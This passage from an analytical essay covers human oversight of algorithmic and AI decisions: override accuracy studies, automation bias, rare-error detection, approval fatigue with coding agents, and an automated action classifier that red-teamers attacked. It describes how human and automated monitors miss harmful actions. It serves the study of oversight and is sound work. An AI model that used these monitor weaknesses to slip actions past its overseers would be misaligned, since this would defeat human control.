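The office's earlier thresholds for a single override also apply to overrides as a whole. At least half must be right if a wrong override and an uncorrected error do equal harm, and at least a third if the uncorrected error does twice as much. An office that doesn't know its detection rate can therefore audit a sample of overrides to check whether enough are right, although the sample won't show how many errors reviewers missed.

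The break-even rate also falls as the system improves. If developers halve the errors to 150 a day and reviewers still catch half of them, *m* has to stay below 0.8 per cent when the harms are equal. Reviewers who once improved decisions may therefore start to make them worse, even if they are as good at their jobs as before.

Researchers who study real overrides seldom know which decisions were correct, so they use proxies such as profit, a later arrest, or how long a new employee stays. Their findings differ widely, partly because the people they studied differed in what they knew and how well they used it.

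### Facts the system has missed

A software fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline created an accidental experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline's screeners, who take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a case (have it investigated). From August 2016, a model gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, using county records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. When the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, the system marked the case as a mandatory screen-in. A screener then needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

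Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and the model calculated some scores from these false inputs. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Screeners overrode 43 per cent of the marks that the fault had wrongly made mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory marks. They could tell wrong marks from correct ones to some extent, even though overriding took extra effort, but they still sent 57 per cent of the wrongly marked cases for investigation.

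The screeners did much better when the fault had made the displayed score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators who then visited the families largely agreed, accepting more than half of the first group for services but only 15 per cent of the second.

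The screeners could correct the scores because they still had the original records. The fault had corrupted the model's inputs, but a screener who had heard the call could also open the family's file and read the history that had reached the model as a zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned to read the records before the model existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

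This is good evidence that staff can recognise a faulty score, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a sound one, because the researchers mainly judged decisions against the model's own corrected score.

People may also know more than a system that has little history to learn from. Kesavan and Kushwaha, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool trained on past sales has little data on a new product, whereas a merchant may have heard what garages are asking for. For an old product, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant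 knows.

### Skill and noise

Private information improves an override only if it is relevant. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish the recorded facts that both a judge and an algorithm can use from the private information and noise that only the judge brings. Private information includes a defendant's remorse, while noise includes the judge's tiredness or a striking detail that predicts little. They found limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

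Much of that evidence comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations. They released 54 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

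Judging these overrides is difficult because of selective labels. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the rival was an algorithm that released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge therefore could not lose the comparison simply by being more lenient.
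2. They estimated how those 80 would have behaved, including the ones in jail. Within a given shift, chance largely determined which judge got which defendant, so the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for low-score defendants against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them.
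3. They repeated this for a range of cut-off scores, which gave them an algorithmic rival for every judge, and then allowed for the role of luck in each judge's results.

The second step depends on the line continuing in the same direction. The researchers also tried weaker assumptions about the missing outcomes, and the main result changed very little.

An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. Taken at face value, the estimates also imply that the people these judges detained were on average less risky than the people they released.

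The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted that in the second half fairly well. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so their override rates would not have identified them. Their years of experience, political party and legal training would not have identified them either. Only a past career in law enforcement clearly mattered, and it made a judge less likely to be in the better group.

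Better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other people with low risk scores, and their accuracy did not measurably improve.

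The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the prevention of misconduct, so comparing them with an algorithm that predicts only misconduct did not favor the algorithm by ignoring other lawful aims. The ranking of judges changed little when the researchers weighted serious crimes more heavily, and the more accurate judges tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

Employers similarly can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they liked. The test was useful, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the typical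 employee left after 99 days, including some weeks of paid training.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired. They adjusted the count for the mix of applicants and the number of vacancies. Hires stayed in the job 6 to 7 per cent less time when their recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between recruiters.

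Some passed-over applicants got a job at the same firm in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired first, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired first, and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. If recruiters had made exceptions only because they had information the test missed, the people hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than the applicants they were chosen over. In the firms that recorded output, the exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either.

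The study was not an experiment, and its data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where an applicant rated green turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a recruiter's judgment may be more useful in hiring for skilled jobs.

Bad overrides can come from habit as well as from bias. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who set prices for clearance sales. A pilot had shown that a new pricing tool raised revenue by almost 6 per cent, but after its launch managers often ignored it. They overrode it more often when stock was selling slowly, because they were used to pricing to clear stock, while the tool was designed to maximise revenue. Zara then changed the screen to show managers the revenue figure alongside a reference point. Among franchises, this raised adherence to the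 tool's recommendations by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 per cent.

The bail results would be a reason for the claims office to base each reviewer's override authority on her record. At the break-even rate, a reviewer with 500 files corrects seven or eight errors a day and overturns as many correct decisions. One day's figures are therefore weak evidence of her skill, but a few weeks of audited files could distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one.

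### Which overrides to accept

An organisation can also test the overrides themselves, as Zalando did in two large experiments described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each know one part of the range well, can override the algorithm with a lower price. They may have noticed a trend that doesn't yet show in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country. Colleagues approve the managers' discounts in batches of up to thousands of products, without considering each price.

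The researchers used the company's existing method for forecasting profit margins at different prices to compare the manager's price with the algorithm's, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, all with overrides in the bottom half of this ranking. For 15 days the company blocked the overrides for a random selection of product groups and allowed the rest. The managers did not know about the test.

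Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 per cent and cut revenue by 60 per cent, but increased profit by 237 per cent. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because the discounted products earned so little. In one half of the sample, they would have lost money without the block.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time the company blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 per cent, and profit showed no clear change overall. Blocking overrides in the top half of the ranking reduced profit. Blocking those in the bottom half seemed to increase it, as in the first experiment, but this estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

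The company could therefore predict, before a price took effect, whether an override was likely to help. Huelden and colleagues explain that the company's own forecast can support a manager's price over the algorithm's because the algorithm works within safety limits that a manager can exceed. These limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, protect the company from bad forecasts. There is more reason to trust a bigger discount when both the manager and the forecast support it than when only one does.

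The claims office could build a similar filter from audited overrides. If the filter accepted 80 per cent of the 150 correct overrides and 30 per cent of the 194 mistaken ones, reviewers would correct 120 errors a day and introduce about 58. Overrides would then reduce errors by about 62 a day, instead of increasing them by 44.

Such a filter also lacks private information, so it may rank a good override low, such as one by a manager who knows that a celebrity has just worn a certain jacket. At Zalando, the low-ranked overrides lost money on average, so the company probably lost little by blocking them. In a hospital, where blocking one override could lead to a death, it would be better to send a low-ranked override quickly to a second person than to reject it. Both Zalando trials were also short and may not have captured the full cost of unsold stock at the end of a season.

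### Feedback and the type of task

Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem of unknown right answers because researchers choose questions whose answers they know. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

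People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison matters more to an organisation deciding whether to let people override a system, because the organisation could run the system without them.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

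| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Change in errors per 100 cases, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% | 4 more |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% | 17 fewer |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

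The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a claim. It seemed to improve performance when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, although that gain could have been chance. In creative work a person can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, whereas a claims reviewer usually has to accept or reject the whole decision.

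The experiments in this analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few tested chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems were easier to work with. But the loss reappeared in an October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, for which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, gathering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

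That shortfall is an average over very different experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Some experiments found a gain instead. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly by themselves did better working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve. They worked on the answers jointly with the AI, which lets a person contribute more than they could by only accepting or rejecting its answers.

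In the 2026 update, combinations also tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The claims office might let the model read invoices and calculate sums, and have reviewers call customers whose documents conflict. Alternatively, people and AI can decide independently, and their answers can then be combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did best, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. A doctor who overrides an AI after seeing its answer has lost some independence from it.

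People also need to find out whether they were right, because otherwise they can't tell an AI's sound explanations from merely plausible ones. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment consisted of one session with 30 cases and no practice. Results tended to be better with feedback, most clearly when the AI also explained its output. When it did, the human and AI together performed about 0.3 better than the better of the two alone if participants got feedback, though this estimate is uncertain, and about 0.3 worse if they didn't.

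None of these experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so something else about the experiments may explain the difference. But the pattern fits the field studies. The recruiters in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had fewer chances to correct mistaken beliefs. A bail judge hears about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but can never learn that someone in jail would have caused no trouble. Ruth is in a similar position when a customer accepts a wrong refusal without complaint. The office could help by sending her the results of audited files each week, including some that she left unchanged.

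### Ordinary errors and rare breakdowns

Most of these studies measured whether people improve a system's ordinary decisions. Organisations also keep people in place to catch rare breakdowns, when a system suddenly makes many errors or absurd ones. Averaging results over normal days can hide the value of catching these breakdowns.

Suppose a faulty update at the claims office makes 4,000 of one day's 10,000 decisions wrong. If reviewers still catch half of the wrong decisions and override 2 per cent of the right ones, they correct 2,000 errors and introduce 120, a net gain of 1,880. With the same skill, these reviewers added a net 44 errors on a normal day, so the gain from one such breakdown offsets the losses from 42 normal days.

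Even if breakdowns happened once a year, the losses on the other days would far exceed the gain. But the office doesn't have to accept those losses to be protected from breakdowns, because catching a breakdown takes different skills and powers from improving ordinary decisions. A reviewer has to judge close cases better than the system does to improve ordinary decisions, but she may only need to notice that something is plainly wrong to catch a breakdown. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing that led to a $23 million textbook, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A reviewer could see that those prices were wrong without forecasting demand. Similarly, a judge who predicts misconduct less accurately than an algorithm could still notice that every defendant on a busy morning had received the same score.

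Short experiments are unlikely to measure this benefit. A fault that occurs on one day a year has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within a 13-day trial such as Zalando's second one. Zalando's results are therefore a good reason to filter everyday overrides, but not to remove the people who could stop the system if it began pricing coats far too low.

The fault in Allegheny's tool was a partial breakdown, which is one reason the screeners there did so much better than the bail judges. They made up for many of the wrong scores without detecting the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have detected it if the screen had shown them the model's inputs.

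The claims office should therefore grant the two powers separately. When several refusals of one kind look wrong in the same way, a reviewer should be able to extend the one-day hold to all refusals of that kind and have someone check the software before the letters go out, even if her record limits her authority to change single decisions.

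## Why reviewers miss errors, and why volume makes it worse

A reviewer with the power to stop a whole batch of refusals will use it only if she notices something wrong with them. How often she notices errors depends on her attention, the evidence in the file, and how strongly she expects the system to be right.

Suppose that the claims office's reviewers open the relevant document for 60 per cent of the wrong decisions. The error is visible in 90 per cent of those documents, and the reviewers are confident enough to override in 80 per cent of the cases where they see it. They therefore catch 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43 per cent, of the day's 300 errors, which is about 130. Clearer documents could raise that number by at most 14, whereas opening the relevant document for 80 per cent of the wrong decisions would raise it by 43.

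A reviewer who expects the system to be right opens fewer documents, and when she sees something odd, she is more likely to assume she has misread it.

### When errors are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to give up the search sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe found that people also want stronger evidence before they report a rare target.

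Demanding stronger evidence can be perfectly sensible. Suppose that each file leaves Ruth with an impression, *x*, of how wrong the decision looks. For right decisions *x* varies around 0, for wrong ones it varies around 2.5, and in both cases it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Some right decisions therefore look worse than some wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, Ruth makes the fewest mistakes by overriding whenever *x* exceeds

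1.25 + ln[(1 − *π*)/*π*] / 2.5,

where *π* is the share of decisions that are wrong. The rarer the errors, the higher this threshold:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Detection rate | Share of right decisions she overrides | Errors left per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 10.6% | 1,056 |
| 10% | 64% | 1.7% | 505 |
| 3% | 44% | 0.4% | 207 |
| 1% | 28% | 0.1% | 82 |

Ruth reads the files equally well in every row. Her detection rate falls by two thirds only because she adjusts to a better system. She is right to adjust, because with a lower threshold, the added mistaken overrides would outnumber the errors prevented. If a manager saw her detection rate drop from 44 to 28 per cent and told her to be more suspicious, the results would get worse.

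Problems arise when the system changes but Ruth's expectation doesn't. On the day of the faulty update, when 4,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers who keep their usual threshold catch about 1,780 of them. If they knew how many were wrong, they would lower the threshold and catch about 3,450.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse tool

Checking also takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when the system is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this with a recruiter who can either accept the AI's advice or make the effort to find out the truth, which is worthwhile only if the advice is wrong often enough. Suppose finding an error is worth 20 times the effort of one check. Ruth will then check everything if 6 per cent of decisions are wrong, and nothing if 3 per cent are. If her checks never fail, halving the system's errors raises the number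 that reach customers from zero to 300.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always, and were told which. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback.

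The recruiters responded much as the model predicts. Those with the 85 per cent tool followed its advice 74 per cent of the time and spent about 19 seconds on each application, roughly as long as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75 per cent tool followed it 53 per cent of the time and spent about 30 seconds.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the worse tool made the right choice about 75 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for those with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance. The worse tool's users did slightly better on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, but that result is borderline. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes do better with a less accurate AI. But a recruiter who copied the better tool every time would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Its users fell about 11 points short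 of that, so they must have overturned more right recommendations than wrong ones. Although the experiment is good evidence that people look less carefully when a tool is better, it gives firms little reason to buy a worse one.

More experienced recruiters did better than novices with the 75 per cent tool and worse than novices with the almost perfect one, because they were more willing to trust their own judgment. But bad advice can mislead experienced people too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists'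 accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

### Doctors and a failing AI

In those two experiments, the AI's accuracy stayed the same once the real task began. A trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a system gets worse while people are using it. The researchers asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI advising them had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but it was right for 90 per cent of the recordings in the first round, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. Each round used the same ten recordings in a new order, so the task got no harder.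 In the last round, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last round was wrong, so they caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors. Anyone who had realised this could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the opposite of each recommendation. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

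Half of the physicians had to record their own classification before they saw the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and expected it to protect people from bad advice. The accuracy of these physicians' first answers stayed about the same throughout, but many then changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In the last round, 52 per cent of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the advice first.

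The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which Schlicker and colleagues tentatively interpret as a sign that they doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. This was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, she should expect the AI to be right in about 86 per cent of cases, whether or not she recorded her own answer first.

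The high rate of disagreement with the AI should have alerted this physician. She would expect to disagree with a working AI on about two recordings in ten, but with an AI that was always wrong she would disagree on about eight. People are bad at keeping such a count in their heads, but software could easily do it. So having reviewers judge first may still be worthwhile as a way to monitor the system across many cases, even though it did not improve the physicians' decisions.

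The physicians in the trial had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the AI's errors. A hospital's system would probably fail less completely, which could make the failure harder to spot.

### Frequent overrides that miss the bias

People can also override a system often and still let its errors through. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure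 and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the AI users which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

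The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when an AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

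The professionals overrode plenty of recommendations, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but they did not single out the discriminatory ones. Advice that people follow only slightly more than half the time can still do harm. If 10,000 choices between equally good applicants move from an even split to 55 per cent for the applicants the AI favours, those applicants get 500 more places.

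Bias was hard to detect partly because it shows up only when someone counts the results of many choices. A reviewer comparing one man and one woman may have good reasons to choose the man, and nothing in the two files shows that the AI prefers men in general. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

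### Fifty-eight seconds per decision

The participants in these experiments had more time than many reviewers have at work. The claims office's 20 reviewers have 58 seconds for each of the 10,000 daily decisions, even if they work eight hours without a break. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking everything would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 reviewers. If each reviewer spent two of their eight hours on breaks, meetings and phone calls, the office would need about 139. Even if they caught every error, the office would pay for nearly three hours of work per error.

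When the number of decisions doubles and the staff doesn't, the time for each decision falls to 29 seconds. The checks weaken without anyone deciding that they should. Reviewers open fewer photographs and detect a smaller share of errors. The override rate falls too, so the system can appear to be improving.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A computer program had flagged the claims because the diagnosis did not match the treatment, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the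 report and said that the program is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests.

Overrides are better documented in public administration. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the group, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Their reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the score was objective. In Allegheny County, screeners overrode about a third of the child-welfare tool's mandatory marks, and the bail judges overrode 18 per cent of their algorithm's recommendations. The screeners and judges also had more information of their own than the clerks, so lack of time can't explain the whole difference.

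The share of errors that reviewers catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the share of decisions that are wrong. If 3 per cent of the claims office's decisions are wrong and its reviewers override 0.6 per cent, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is correct. A low override rate alone does not prove that reviewers are failing, because the system may be right.

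### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent raises the volume further because it takes many actions to complete one task. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is 18 per cent. A user who must approve every action but catches only 14 per cent of the harmful ones lowers that chance to 16 per cent. A check that catches 89 per cent lowers it to about 2 per cent.

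Both detection rates come from a test by the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most actions by default. In the test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while a separate automated classifier that reviews each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

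The two methods overlapped almost completely. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. People may take more care with their own files. But the company's data on real use also suggest that many users approve without reading. Users accept 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but to reject so many they must read at least some of them.

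Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published when manual approval was still the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

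Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they oversee the agent, from approving each action to supervising with the power to interrupt, rather than losing interest. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if experienced users paid no closer attention. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. The figures measure how often users interrupted, not how many errors they caught. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions.

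On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people check less of the work where a mistake may be hardest to undo.

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, criticised repeated approvals on similar grounds. He said that people asked to approve one action after another do well at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compared them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day and, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. Amazon's alternative is to limit in advance what each agent can do and to hold the person who deployed it responsible for the result.

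Brandwine offered experience rather than data, though the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test fits his description. Holding someone responsible prevents a harmful action only if it makes that person set tighter limits beforehand. Amazon still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after a series of incidents the company added reviews by senior engineers for code changes made with AI. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. The two policies are compatible because a senior engineer who reads one complete change can see what it is meant to do, while a user who approves its 200 steps one by one may never see the whole change.

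### Does supervising an AI erode skill?

A reviewer might also become worse at the job over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent does less of the work herself, so she gets less practice and follows the details less closely. She then finds it harder to judge the agent's work and delegates more, which reduces her practice further. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases and takes away the routine work that would have prepared them.

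The best field evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

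Skills do not all fade at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next, which are the mental skills an overseer needs most. The trouble was greater for pilots who tended to let their minds wander while the automation was flying.

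Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions, and reports from programmers who feel distant from the code they have to review. This evidence is weaker, because brain connectivity while writing an essay is a poor guide to whether someone can spot a bad database command a year later, and programmers who feel distant from the code may still catch errors.

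Some people object that users will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a chain of actions while it is still running. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. The experienced users of Claude Code may have adapted, if their interruptions are well timed.

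The evidence supports the claim that people can lose skill when they stop doing a task. But a reviewer who opens the photographs, reads the policy and reaches her own conclusion is still doing most of the task. The reviewer most at risk is one who clicks "confirm" every few seconds, and a heavy workload pushes people into that habit.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help overseers but have not tested them, and the evidence for these methods varies widely.

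*Automated first checks* have the clearest support, mainly from Anthropic's test, in which the check's detection rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Before the change of default, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with invented harmful actions. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. An office would also want to know how many harmless actions such a check blocks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the claims office, a fixed rule could compare each invoice's date with the dates on the customer's photographs and hold any refusal where they conflict. That rule would have caught the burst-pipe error without Ruth, but fixed rules miss any kind of error that nobody has written a rule for.

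The case for fewer prompts is reasonable but less direct. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, and users reject plans far more often than single actions. But no one in these studies randomly gave some users fewer requests and measured the harm that followed. Fewer prompts would also help only if the right ones remained.

Once a system is in use, an office can plant errors to keep measuring how many its reviewers catch. If the claims office plants five in Ruth's 500 files each day, after 20 working days it has 100 known errors and can estimate her detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. Finding 100 real errors would mean checking about 3,300 random files, which would take about 280 hours. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and the software must withdraw them before any letters go out. Ruth should know that the office does this,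 and why. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers can turn such monitoring into surveillance, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure rather than on the job.

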